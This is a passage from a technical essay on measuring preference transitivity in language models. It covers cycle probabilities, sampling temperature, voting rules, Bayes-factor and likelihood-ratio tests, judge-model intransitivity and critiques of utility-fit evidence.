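A low rate of cycles does not show that a chooser has a ranking. In *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) studied a chooser with no ranking. This chooser compares two lotteries by drawing a prize from each and picking the lottery whose prize is larger, with new draws for each comparison. They proved that the choices among three lotteries form a cycle with probability at most 8/27, or about 30%.

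The three portfolios of the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox reach this limit. With winning probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 5/9, the answers form a cycle in one direction with probability 20/81 and in the other with probability 4/81. The total is 8/27, so even though the majority preferences are cyclic, the answers in a single round of three questions are transitive about 70% of the time.

Rubinstein and Segal show that a chooser who draws a new ranking for each question produces a circle with probability at most 1/3. By the triangle inequality, the three probabilities around a circle have a sum s between 1 and 2. The product of three numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the probability of a circle is at most (s/3)³ + ((3 − s)/3)³. This bound is largest at s = 1 and s = 2, where it equals 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3. Jim's adviser produces circles with this probability.

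Someone who tosses a coin to choose within each pair of three options produces a cycle 25% of the time, so choosers with no preference and choosers with a firm majority cycle differ very little in how often they produce cycles. Rubinstein and Segal conclude that a small number of cycles does not prove that people follow a transitive preference and make occasional mistakes. A majority ranking of three options is also weak evidence against a mixture of several rankings. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) reports a simulation that assigned random weights to the six possible rankings, and only about 6% of the weightings gave a majority cycle.

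Transitive answers are stronger evidence against coin-tossing when there are more options. Rubinstein and Segal point out that when a chooser compares random draws from n identical lotteries, the probability of a cycle through all n approaches 1 as n grows. With ten options, coin-toss answers form a complete ranking about once in ten million times, so a complete ranking from one answer per pair is strong evidence, while a transitive triple is hardly any.

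Memory can also reduce the number of circles without giving the chooser a preference. In another version of the model, the chooser remembers the last prize drawn but not the one before. Suppose lottery A pays 3 or 0 with equal probability, B always pays 2 and C always pays 1. If the chooser compares A with B, then B with C, then C with a fresh draw of A, a circle appears whenever A pays 3 the first time and 0 the second, which happens a quarter of the time. If the order is B with C, C with A, then A with B, the same draw of A is used in both of its comparisons, so no circle can occur. When each lottery has two prizes, an organiser who picks the best order in advance can keep the rate of circles to at most 1/16, and one who sees the first result before choosing the next pair can eliminate them. The same effect is possible when a language model answers several questions in one conversation.

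### Temperature

Lowering the temperature sharpens choice probabilities much as voting does, provided the answer is a single token. If the odds of a over b are p/(1 − p) at temperature 1, then at temperature τ they are

(p/(1 − p))^(1/τ).

Halving the temperature squares the odds but doesn't change the majority choice or which grades of stochastic transitivity hold. As the temperature approaches zero, a single sampled answer gives the same result as a vote over an unlimited number of samples.

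Like voting, a change of temperature can break the triangle inequality, and a higher temperature can restore it. The table gives p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c), which must not exceed 1, for the two advisers from the opening example, as if they were models with an adjustable temperature:

| Chooser | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser (majority cycle) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
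| Bob's adviser (ranking, weak grade only) | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

As temperature rises, every choice probability approaches 1/2, and so does p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c), so any triple without certain answers satisfies the triangle inequality at a high enough temperature. As temperature falls, all three probabilities in a ranked triple approach 1, and the inequality holds only if p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) is at most 1. This means that the minority answer for a and c must be no more likely than the other two minority answers combined. Minority answers disappear fastest where the odds are most lopsided, so the condition eventually fails if a and c are the closest pair. With strict majorities, a triple therefore satisfies the triangle inequality at every temperature exactly when it is moderately transitive. For all other triples, whether the model behaves as if it draws rankings depends on the temperature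 the operator chooses.

These results hold for one layout of the question. If an experimenter averages the probabilities from both orders of presentation, the majority is still the same at every temperature, because it depends only on the sign of the sum of the two logit gaps. However, the ranking of the averages by size can change with temperature, so moderate and strong stochastic transitivity may no longer hold.

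When the model reasons in writing first, even the majority can change. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every possible text z that could precede it:

p(a,b) = Σ P(z) × P(a | z).

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of the reasoning paths that lead to it. Temperature rescales the token probabilities within each path, which is different from rescaling the answer probabilities themselves, and it can change the majority answer. Suppose the model can open its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first opening always leads to b and the other two always lead to a. At temperature 1 the model answers a 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the openings have weights proportional to 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and a's share is 53%. At 0.25 it is 39%, and near zero the model always takes the first opening and answers b. The majority switches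 from a to b at a temperature of about 0.415. Since each pair of options has its own reasoning paths, changing the temperature could turn a ranking into a cycle, or a cycle into a ranking.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 chains of reasoning per question at each of twelve temperatures from four small Qwen3 models. Average accuracy hardly depended on temperature, but some hard questions were solvable only at certain temperatures. On one competition problem, the 4-billion-parameter model was right in two of 1,024 chains at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Two correct answers could not win a vote, and the difference between two and none could be chance. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that majority-voting accuracy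 varied with temperature and that the best range differed between models. Temperature could have changed which answer was in the majority, but it could equally have widened the margin of the same majority answer.

### One vote over the whole list

A builder with several options can also show the model the entire list, ask for the best one, and take the most frequent answer. This takes one question instead of one for every pair, but it can give a different result. Suppose a model draws the ranking abc for 40% of its answers, cba for 35% and bca for 25%:

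| Option | First places | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | – | 40% | 40% |
| b | 25% | 60% | – | 65% |
| c | 35% | 60% | 35% | – |

The list vote puts a first and b last. In pairs, b beats both rivals and a loses to both, so the majority relation is b, c, a, the reverse of the order by first places. Option b comes last in the list vote because it is the second choice in the two most common rankings. A third method, asking for complete rankings and keeping the most frequent one, returns abc.

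Under Luce's model, the list vote and the pair vote would agree, because the option with the larger v wins both. Here the odds of a over b are 40 to 25 on the list and 40 to 60 in the pair, so adding c changes the odds, which violates Luce's choice axiom. Running both votes therefore also tests the axiom.

The list vote can also need more samples than the pairwise votes. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for votes among any number of answers. If the leading answer leads the runner-up by γ, the vote returns it with probability at least 1 − r exp(−Kγ²/2), where r is the number of rival answers. For two answers, γ is 2m and the bound matches the one for pairs. In the example, a leads c by only 0.05 on the list, so keeping the risk of error to 5% requires 2,952 samples. The three pairs need 205 samples each, or 615 in total.

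The right vote depends on how the builder will use the result. If the system will always choose among all three options together, counting first places describes its behaviour. If options may be added or removed, an option that loses to each rival separately is a poor one to keep. The example also assumes that the model draws from the same rankings in both formats. Listing all three options is a different prompt from showing a pair, so a researcher would have to measure choices from the list separately.

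### Does the majority answer reveal a preference?

Treating the option a model picks more often as the one it prefers requires a further assumption. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) examines this assumption for human choosers. Suppose a person picks x over y when the value they place on x minus the value they place on y, plus a random error with an average of zero, is positive. If the errors are symmetric about zero, the person picks the more valued option at least half the time, so majorities follow the person's values and cannot form a cycle.

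When errors are skewed, the majority can favor the worse option. Suppose x is worth 1 more than y, and the error added to that difference is −2 on 60% of occasions and +3 on the other 40%. The average error is zero, but the person picks y 60% of the time, so taking more samples makes a majority for y more likely.

Skewed errors can produce a majority cycle even when the underlying values are fixed and transitive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give x, y and z the values 3, 2 and 1, and choose errors that average zero but reverse the choice a third of the time for x and y and for y and z, and two thirds of the time for x and z. The resulting probabilities are the same as those of Jim's adviser. They call the assumption that errors are symmetric untestable, because nobody observes the errors directly. Even when majority choices form a ranking, it may not match the underlying values.

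Their remedy uses response times. People decide faster when they clearly favour one option, so a quick answer indicates a strong inclination at that moment. The condition they derive is that, for every time limit t, the person must have picked x within t at least as often as y within t:

p(x,y) F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) F(y,x)(t),

where F(x,y)(t) is the share of x choices that took no longer than t. If this holds for every t, the person values x at least as much as y, however skewed the errors are.

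Let V be the value difference plus the error on a given occasion, so that the person picks x when V is positive, and picks faster the further V is from zero. Choosing x within t then means that V ≥ s for some level s, and choosing y within t means that V ≤ −s. The condition therefore means that, for every s, V ≥ s at least as often as V ≤ −s. Adding this up over all s shows that the average of V cannot be negative. Because the errors average zero, that average is the true difference in value.

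When t is large enough to include every answer, the condition requires p(x,y) to be at least 1/2. It therefore never contradicts a majority, but some majorities don't meet it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied it to two earlier experiments on gambles, with 60 and 30 people. Averaged across people, 19% of majority cycles in the first experiment and 40% in the second met the condition at every link. The researchers regard these cycles as conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences.

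That claim is too strong for some of the individual cases. The theorem applies to exact frequencies and response-time distributions, but the second experiment asked each question only 20 times. One participant's confirmed cycle includes a link supported by 12 of 20 choices, and someone indifferent between the two options would reach 12 or more about a quarter of the time. The method also assumes that response time depends only on strength of preference.

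The response-time remedy does not carry over directly to language models, because a one-token answer takes essentially the same computation whether the choice is close or lopsided. But the noise is known to be the double exponential noise of Luce's model, and the difference between two such draws is symmetric about zero. The majority therefore shows which label has the higher logit in that prompt. The gap between the logits may still reflect the layout rather than the options, because a bias towards the letter A shifts the gap, and more sampling does not average it away.

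When the model reasons before choosing, much of the variation in its choices comes from which line of reasoning it happens to follow, and this variation need not be symmetric. Reasoning length might substitute for response time, but a researcher would first have to show that models reason more briefly when one option is clearly preferred.

### What a vote discards, and who breaks the cycle

A majority vote keeps the winner of each pair but discards how often it won. That margin matters because an option chosen 51% of the time may fall behind after a small change of wording, while one chosen 99% of the time probably will not. The vote also hides the mix of rankings behind the answers. A model that always follows the ranking bca gives the same majorities as the mixture above, in which 40% of answers come from a ranking with a on top. Chawla and colleagues argue that training puts a population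 of perspectives into one model, and that cycles can appear when a vote combines them, even if each perspective is consistent. If so, a builder who keeps only the winners cannot see the disagreement that caused the cycle.

If the majorities do form a cycle and the builder needs a ranking, some rule has to override at least one majority. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.7, b beats c with 0.6 and c beats a with 0.55. Several standard rules from the theory of voting apply:

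- *Ranked Pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, removes the weakest link. Here that is c over a, and the result is a, b, c.
- *Kemeny–Young* picks the ranking that agrees with the largest total share of answers. It also gives a, b, c, with 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.75 out of a possible 3.
- *Slater* picks the ranking that reverses the fewest majorities. Three rankings reverse only one each, so it cannot choose between them.
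- *Borda scores* are 0.575 for a, 0.475 for c and 0.45 for b, which gives a, c, b.

*p-orderings* (2025) places the first three rules in a single family, with Ranked Pairs at one end. The samples provide no basis for choosing one rule over another. Ranked Pairs and Borda scores rank b and c in opposite orders on the same data, and the model would give the same answers whichever rule the builder adopted.

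When samples are treated as voters who each hold a ranking, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to any voting rule that accepts every set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, orders each pair without regard to other options, and gives no single voter control. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) expresses the theorem in terms of cycles. Every such rule, including pairwise majority, produces a cycle for some set of voters. A method that always returns a ranking must therefore give up one of the four conditions. Borda scores and Ranked Pairs both let a third option affect the order of two others.

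In the cycle where every majority is 0.6, no majority is weakest. Ranked Pairs would still remove one in practice, because the observed shares from 101 samples per pair would almost always differ slightly. Sampling noise would determine whether the output was abc, bca or cab, and repeating the whole procedure would give a different ranking about two times out of three.

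## How transitive measured language-model choices are

Sampling noise also makes it harder to measure how consistent a model is. With only twenty answers for each pair of options, for example, a researcher often can't tell a true majority cycle from one produced by chance. Transitivity tests are meant to distinguish the two, but their results depend heavily on how they treat pairs near an even split.

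### Why a count of cycles misleads

Suppose a model ranks a above b above c and picks the higher-ranked option of every pair with the same probability. A researcher takes 20 answers per pair and checks whether the observed shares satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The true probabilities satisfy it in every row below, but the observed shares often don't:

| True probability for each pair | Observed shares violate weak transitivity | Observed majorities form a cycle |
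|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 14% |
| 0.55 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 2% |

The middle column is larger because it includes ties. If each pair can end in a win, a tie or a loss, three pairs have 27 possible outcomes, 14 of which violate weak transitivity, so a count of violations partly measures how close the pairs are to even.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models, which are language models that compare two systems' answers to an instruction and pick the better one. The paper averaged each preference over both orders of the answers and treated any average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. With that rule, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 21% to 23% of instructions, depending on which three systems it judged, compared with 2% or less without the rule. The rule had such a large effect because GPT-3.5-Turbo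 chose largely by position, which left most of its averaged preferences close to 0.5.

One remedy is to compare the number of cycles with the number that a chooser with known behavior would produce on the same pairs. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred, and planned two such comparisons. One chooser tosses a coin, and the other answers at random with probabilities from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the language model's own choices. Both answer the same pairs as the language model, the same number of times. Using the same pairs matters because Jee and Shaw's procedure deliberately paired films of similar estimated strength, where noise produces the most cycles.

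### What a Bayes factor measures

A Bayes factor accounts for the uncertainty in the counts. It is the probability of the observed answers under one model divided by their probability under another. Song and colleagues compared a constrained model, which allows only the tables of choice probabilities that satisfy a transitivity condition, with an unconstrained model, which allows every table. If all tables are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor is the probability that the condition holds given the answers, divided by its prior probability.

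For five options, weak transitivity holds in 11.7% of all tables, so the Bayes factor in its favor can't exceed 1/0.117, or about 8.5, even if the answers make it practically certain. Mixtures of rankings fill 5% of the space, so their maximum is 20. Song and colleagues follow a convention that treats a Bayes factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for a condition, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. With three options, weak transitivity holds in 75% of tables and its maximum Bayes factor is 1.33, so by this standard no experiment on three options could produce substantial evidence for it.

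A model with no preference can get a high Bayes factor for the mixture of rankings. If a model splits ten to ten on every pair of five options, the Bayes factor for the mixture is about 19, close to its maximum. The Bayes factor for weak transitivity is only 1, because the probability of weak transitivity stays at 11.7%. The mixture does well because the table with 1/2 in every cell lies deep inside the linear ordering polytope, and the sampling error in 20 answers per pair is seldom large enough to reach the polytope's faces. A model that always picked whichever option came first would get the same Bayes factors once the researcher pooled the two orders, because every pair would come out at ten to ten.

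The result reverses for a model that always follows one ranking. Weak transitivity then reaches its maximum Bayes factor of 8.5, while the mixture of rankings has a lower one, because a single ranking is a corner of the polytope and many of the tables near a corner lie outside the polytope. Which condition has the higher Bayes factor therefore depends a good deal on how decisive the model is.

### A test that can confirm weak transitivity

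Most statistical tests of transitivity assume that it holds and reject it only if the data contradict it. With few answers, such a test rarely rejects transitivity, so passing it is weak evidence that transitivity holds. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* instead assumes that weak transitivity fails, so a rejection is evidence that it holds. Textbook critical values don't apply at the edges and corners of the set of intransitive tables, which complicates the mathematics. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober had already described such boundary problems in testing transitivity.

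For each pair, let x be the observed share of answers for one option and n the number of answers. The distance of the pair from an even split is

D = 2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))].

Suppose the observed majorities rank a above b and b above c. The true probabilities could still be intransitive in two ways. Either a does not really beat c, or a does not really beat b and b does not really beat c. The test takes the smaller of D(a,c) and D(a,b) + D(b,c) for every triple and keeps the smallest result. If that exceeds 4.23, the test confirms weak transitivity at the 5% level.

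If the higher-ranked option wins 14 of 20 answers on every pair, the statistic is 3.29, below the 4.23 cutoff, and the test confirms nothing. At 15 of 20 it is 5.23, which is enough. With 100 answers per pair, 61 wins are enough. The cutoff is a large-sample approximation, and the paper's simulations start at 100 answers per pair, so the figures for 20 answers are only a rough guide.

The cutoff is the same for any number of options. If weak transitivity fails, at least one triple is intransitive, and the test can wrongly confirm weak transitivity only if that triple clears the cutoff, which happens at most about 5% of the time. Passing still becomes harder with more options, because every triple has to clear the cutoff.

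The likelihood-ratio test is much stricter than the Bayes factor. If there are five options and the higher-ranked one wins 14 of 20 answers in each of the ten pairs, the probability of weak transitivity rises from 11.7% to about 79%. That is a Bayes factor of about 6.7, which counts as substantial evidence. The likelihood-ratio test does not confirm weak transitivity at the 5% level, because the chance of being wrong is still about one in five.

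The new test's error rate stayed close to 5% in simulations with two pairs exactly even, the case in which a false confirmation is most likely. The error rate of an earlier test, which requires every pair to be at least a set distance from even, was well above 5% and rose with more answers. But the earlier test was generally better at recognising a true ranking when that requirement was met and the margins were small.

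### Llama models choosing between gambles

Song and colleagues took their gambles from experiments on people, with three sets from Tversky's 1969 study and two from later work by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. In one set, the options run in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky designed such sets to provoke cycles. Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so a person may just take the larger prize, but the chances at the two ends of the list differ too much to ignore.

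The ten Llama models were six versions of Llama 2 and four of Llama 3. Half were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and half were chat or instruct models, which are trained further to answer users. The base models sometimes rambled. One wrote that it chose gamble 1, that it chose gamble 2, and that it could not choose. So the researchers ended each prompt with "I choose Gamble" and let the model generate only one more token. They also used six wordings, which gave the chance as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign, or with the word "dollars".

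Song and colleagues computed 600 Bayes factors, half for weak transitivity and half for the mixture of rankings, from 60,000 choices. The choices covered five sets of 20 ordered pairs, each presented in six formats to ten models with ten random seeds. Only 11 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture of rankings and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. In eight of the 11 cases, the prompt gave the chance of winning as a percentage, and in six of those eight the prize also had a dollar sign.

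Song and colleagues conclude that the models generally satisfied transitivity. Their experiment shows that firm violations are rare, but it is weaker evidence that the models had rankings. They collected only about 20 answers per pair in each format, and perhaps fewer independent ones, because the appendix lists one of the ten seeds twice and a repeated seed normally reproduces the same answer. They also pooled both orders of presentation before testing, so a model that picked by position would have passed the test.

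They found that the mixture of rankings had the highest Bayes factor in most cases, and consistently for the base models, even though it is the stricter condition. Its strictness may partly explain this, since a condition that starts at 5% has more room to rise than one that starts at 11.7%, and near-even answers favor it. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, for which weak transitivity more often had the higher Bayes factor, as it would for a model that follows one ranking decisively.

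The same reasoning may explain why only the chat and instruct models failed. If every choice probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the triangle inequality cannot fail, because p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) is at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A model can violate it only if some of its choice probabilities fall outside that range. If their extra training made the chat and instruct models more decisive, they would have had more opportunities to fail, whether or not they were less consistent. Song and colleagues instead suggest that the extra training made answers more variable.

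### Moral choices read from token probabilities

Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading first-token probabilities. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick which of two briefly described acts was morally worse. Each act breaks one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. In one, a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture. In another, a coach celebrates with the opposing team.

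There were six blocks of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and the researchers presented each block in two orders. Five models therefore produced 60 choice sets, each with 21 probabilities. Wasson and colleagues checked every set against weak transitivity, against a version that requires every pair to follow one ranking with probability at least 0.9, and against the mixture of rankings:

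| Model | Weak transitivity | One ranking at 0.9 or more | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The models' choices formed a ranking in 36 of 60 sets. Random choices would do so in about 0.14 sets on average, a rate of 0.24%, so the models' choices clearly have a lot of structure. But the other 24 sets had no ranking, and most of the 36 rankings included at least one pair that the model decided with less than 90% certainty.

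Llama 4 followed one ranking with at least 90% certainty on all 21 pairs in one set, yet that set failed the test for a mixture of rankings. This can happen when a model is almost certain about most pairs and slightly less certain about one. For example, if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are 0.999 and p(a,c) is 0.95, the triangle inequality fails, though it would hold at a temperature of 5. A failure here shows that the model's probabilities at temperature 1 are not an exact mixture of rankings, which is a much smaller fault than having no ranking. Wasson and colleagues also don't state the numerical tolerance of their test, which could matter for sets so close to a corner of the polytope.

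The order of presentation was a more serious problem. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models often gave different answers when asked to compare A with B and B with A. In Wasson and colleagues' 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or its violations in 26 and changed whether weak transitivity held in eight. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same ranking and violations in both orders for three of its six blocks. DeepSeek's results were the same in both orders for one block, and the other three models' for none.

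Grok's first block, Gemini's fifth and Llama 4's fifth each produced a ranking in both orders, but each block's two rankings disagreed on 20 of the 21 pairs. All six of these sets are among the 36 that satisfied weak transitivity. A model that always picks the first description it reads can also pass if the researcher lists the options in one fixed sequence, because its majorities will follow that sequence, and reversing the order will reverse them all. The rankings differed between models, so position cannot be the whole explanation, but passing the test in one layout is poor evidence of a moral ranking.

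Even the stable parts of the rankings are hard to interpret. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, and authority and loyalty filled the bottom two places in 20. But in every block, the people who originally rated the descriptions also judged the physical-care violations to be worse than the loyalty violations, so the models may have been responding to how bad each act was rather than to the principle it broke.

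### How pooling creates a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, a common practice in studies of moral judgment. The results looked far more orderly, with four of the five models, all except Llama 4, satisfying both weak transitivity and the mixture of rankings. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most human participants in an earlier study did. Gemini's averages satisfied the mixture of rankings even though none of its 12 individual sets had.

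They call this an aggregation artifact. The linear ordering polytope is convex, so the average of any points inside it is also inside. If a model's choices fit a mixture of rankings in every layout, their average therefore fits one too. But the average of points outside the polytope can also fall inside it. Suppose a model always chooses a over b, b over c and c over a in one layout, and makes the opposite choices in another. Both sets of choices are cycles, but their average is 1/2 for every pair, which is the centre of the polytope and satisfies every grade of stochastic transitivity.

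Any disagreement between layouts or blocks pulls the averages towards 1/2 in this way. For seven options too, the point where every average is 1/2 lies well inside the polytope, so the average passes more easily when the separate sets agree less.

The tables that satisfy weak transitivity do not form a convex region, so averaging can destroy weak transitivity as well as create it. Wasson and colleagues give an example:

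| | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | a, b, c |
| Another choice set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | b, c, a |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | cycle |

For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, pooling produced rankings that matched none of the model's individual choice sets. The paper reports this for all the models, but GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is the same as its ranking in both orders of the fourth block.

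Pooling the two orders is reasonable because it removes position bias, but pooling different descriptions mixes separate questions. For example, a model might sensibly judge cruelty to a cat worse than disloyalty to a team, but treason worse than a slap. Wasson and colleagues pooled both orders and blocks, so their result does not show how much of the new ranking came from cancelling position bias and how much from mixing questions.

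Anyone who measures preferences by voting should test each question's choice probabilities before pooling them. A ranking that appears only in the average predicts average behavior, but it can be wrong about which of two particular descriptions the model will choose.

### Judge models and the choice of baseline

Developers often rank new language models by how often a judge model prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline system. Xu and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on the baseline. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 systems' answers in pairs, using instructions from the standard AlpacaEval collection and showing each pair in both orders. They then used each system in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the systems held the same position in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

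Xu and colleagues found no majority cycles when they averaged the judge's preferences over all instructions, so this instability did not come from such cycles. A cycle appeared only when they simulated a procedure with a single call per comparison and a random order.

A ranking can change with the baseline even when majority choices contain no cycle, because only strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that a majority winner does at least as well as the loser against every baseline. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split evenly at 0.50, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus with probability 0.72, while GPT-4o beat it with probability 0.68. These figures satisfy moderate transitivity but violate strong transitivity if the split is exactly even. Chawla and colleagues found significant violations of strong transitivity for every model and dataset they tested.

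Xu and colleagues attribute the ranking's dependence on the baseline to the judge's intransitive preferences, but a judge with consistent, transitive preferences on every instruction could also produce it. Suppose half the instructions ask for code and half ask for prose. From best to worst, the judge always ranks four systems a, c, b, d on code and b, d, a, c on prose. With c as the baseline, a wins every comparison and b wins half, so a ranks above b. With d as the baseline, b wins every comparison and a wins half, so b ranks above a.

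Comparing every system with every other one removes the need to choose a baseline. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons and checked the resulting order against Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes. With a correction for judges' preference for long answers, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. This is a modest gain for 20 systems, and it does not show that the judge's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model.

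With the tie rule, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, gave intransitive preferences on about 4% of instructions when the three systems differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. Without the tie rule, the figures were 0.25% and 2.9%. Most of these cases involved position bias, since at least one of the three preferences changed when the presentation order did.

Newer judges also vary. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports transitivity violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Its definition excludes triples in which one answer wins both of its comparisons, because these cannot form a cycle. If the percentages also exclude those triples, coin tosses would violate transitivity well above the usual 25% of the time, and all three judges are further from random than they first appear.

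A low rate of cycles also does not mean that a second run would give the same ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models decide which of two homeless households, or two emergency patients, should have priority. To count cycles they used a formula from 1940. If option i wins s(i) of its comparisons, the number of circular triples among n options is

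n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(i)(s(i) − 1)/2.

The first term counts all the triples, and the sum counts the transitive ones, because each transitive triple has exactly one option that beats the other two. Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most consistent across runs. DeepSeek was often between them on both measures.

Pokharel and colleagues point out that the two measures are logically independent. A judge that draws a new random ranking for every run never produces a cycle, though its rankings are unrelated from run to run. A judge can also be stable and intransitive if it repeats the same cyclic answers every time.

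### Judging after written reasoning

Most of these measurements come from models that answered immediately. Many people now use models that write out their reasoning first. This reasoning could make choices more consistent if the model applies the same criterion throughout, or less consistent if it uses a different criterion for each pair.

In a small test, Xu and colleagues took three systems of similar quality and asked GPT-4-Turbo to write out its reasoning before it gave a verdict. Its preferences became less sensitive to position, and the number of instructions on which all three preferences stayed the same when the order changed rose from 217 to 301. But the number of instructions with intransitive preferences also rose, from 68 to 153 with the tie rule and from 23 to 47 without it. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria reduced intransitivity slightly when it answered directly, but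 not when it also reasoned.

The measurement method may account for part of the increase. When a judge answers directly, its token probabilities reflect all its uncertainty. When it writes out an argument first, that argument usually almost determines the verdict, so each call is closer to a single vote from one line of reasoning. Four such votes per pair, two in each presentation order, leave a lot of sampling noise, which produces cycles among systems of similar quality. A fair comparison would sample many chains of reasoning for every pair and test the resulting choice probabilities.

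GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model that reasoned only because it was prompted to, and the test covered only one group of three systems. The results may not carry over to models trained to reason. Wasson and colleagues call it an open question whether deliberation adds transitive structure, and suggest testing this by recovering choices from the full answers of reasoning models.

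## What a good utility fit does and does not show

The tests in the last section check whether the choice probabilities meet a condition such as weak stochastic transitivity. Many researchers instead fit a utility model, find that it predicts the choices well, and conclude that the choices are coherent. The best-known example is *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues use the quality of a Thurstone fit as their main evidence that language models have value systems.

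### How Utility Engineering measures coherence

The 500 outcomes in the study range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair of outcomes it used, the team asked the model for its preference ten times in each of the two orders, at temperature 1, and pooled the 20 answers into one choice probability. The team tested 23 models, the best of which date from 2024.

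Some models answered "A" regardless of which outcome was labeled A. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked A in both orders. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model learned to always pick A as a way to show indifference when it has to choose. As evidence, they report that the utility fit improves a great deal across many models when they average the two orders, which turns "always A" into a probability of 0.5 for each outcome.

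That evidence doesn't distinguish indifference from a bias towards one label. Suppose a model's logits favor a over b by 1, and also favor whichever option is labeled A by 3. The model picks a 98% of the time when a is option A and 12% of the time when a is option B. The average is 0.55, but without the bias it would be 0.73. Averaging would improve the fit here too, because it cancels the bias, and the car example would look the same. Averaging never reverses the majority, but it makes a mild preference look like almost none.

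The utility model is Thurstone's with unequal variances and independent options, so each outcome has its own mean and variance, giving 1,000 parameters to estimate. The team queried 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, about 7%. They began with randomly chosen pairs, fitted the model, and then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had few comparisons so far. They evaluated the model on randomly chosen pairs held out from fitting. A prediction counts as accurate if the fitted model and the observed answers favor the same outcome.

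They also report the average confidence, which is the share of answers that went to the more popular option of a pair, and the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes form a cycle. For comparison, they fitted the same model to a chooser that answers "A" or "B" at random:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
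| Probability of a cycle | 2.5% | 33% |

The random chooser's confidence matches theory, since the more frequent side of a fair coin gets 58.8% of 20 tosses on average. The cycle figures are harder to interpret. The paper gives them as logarithms, −1.61 and −0.484, which the table converts from base ten because the paper's chart uses that base. This puts the random chooser's cycle rate at 33%, but random majorities should form cycles 25% of the time. The paper also says that the rate falls below 1% for the largest models, yet GPT-4o, among the strongest it tested, is at about 2.5%. The appendix that the paper cites for the procedure doesn't describe it, so the rule for counting cycles, including what happens to ties, is unclear.

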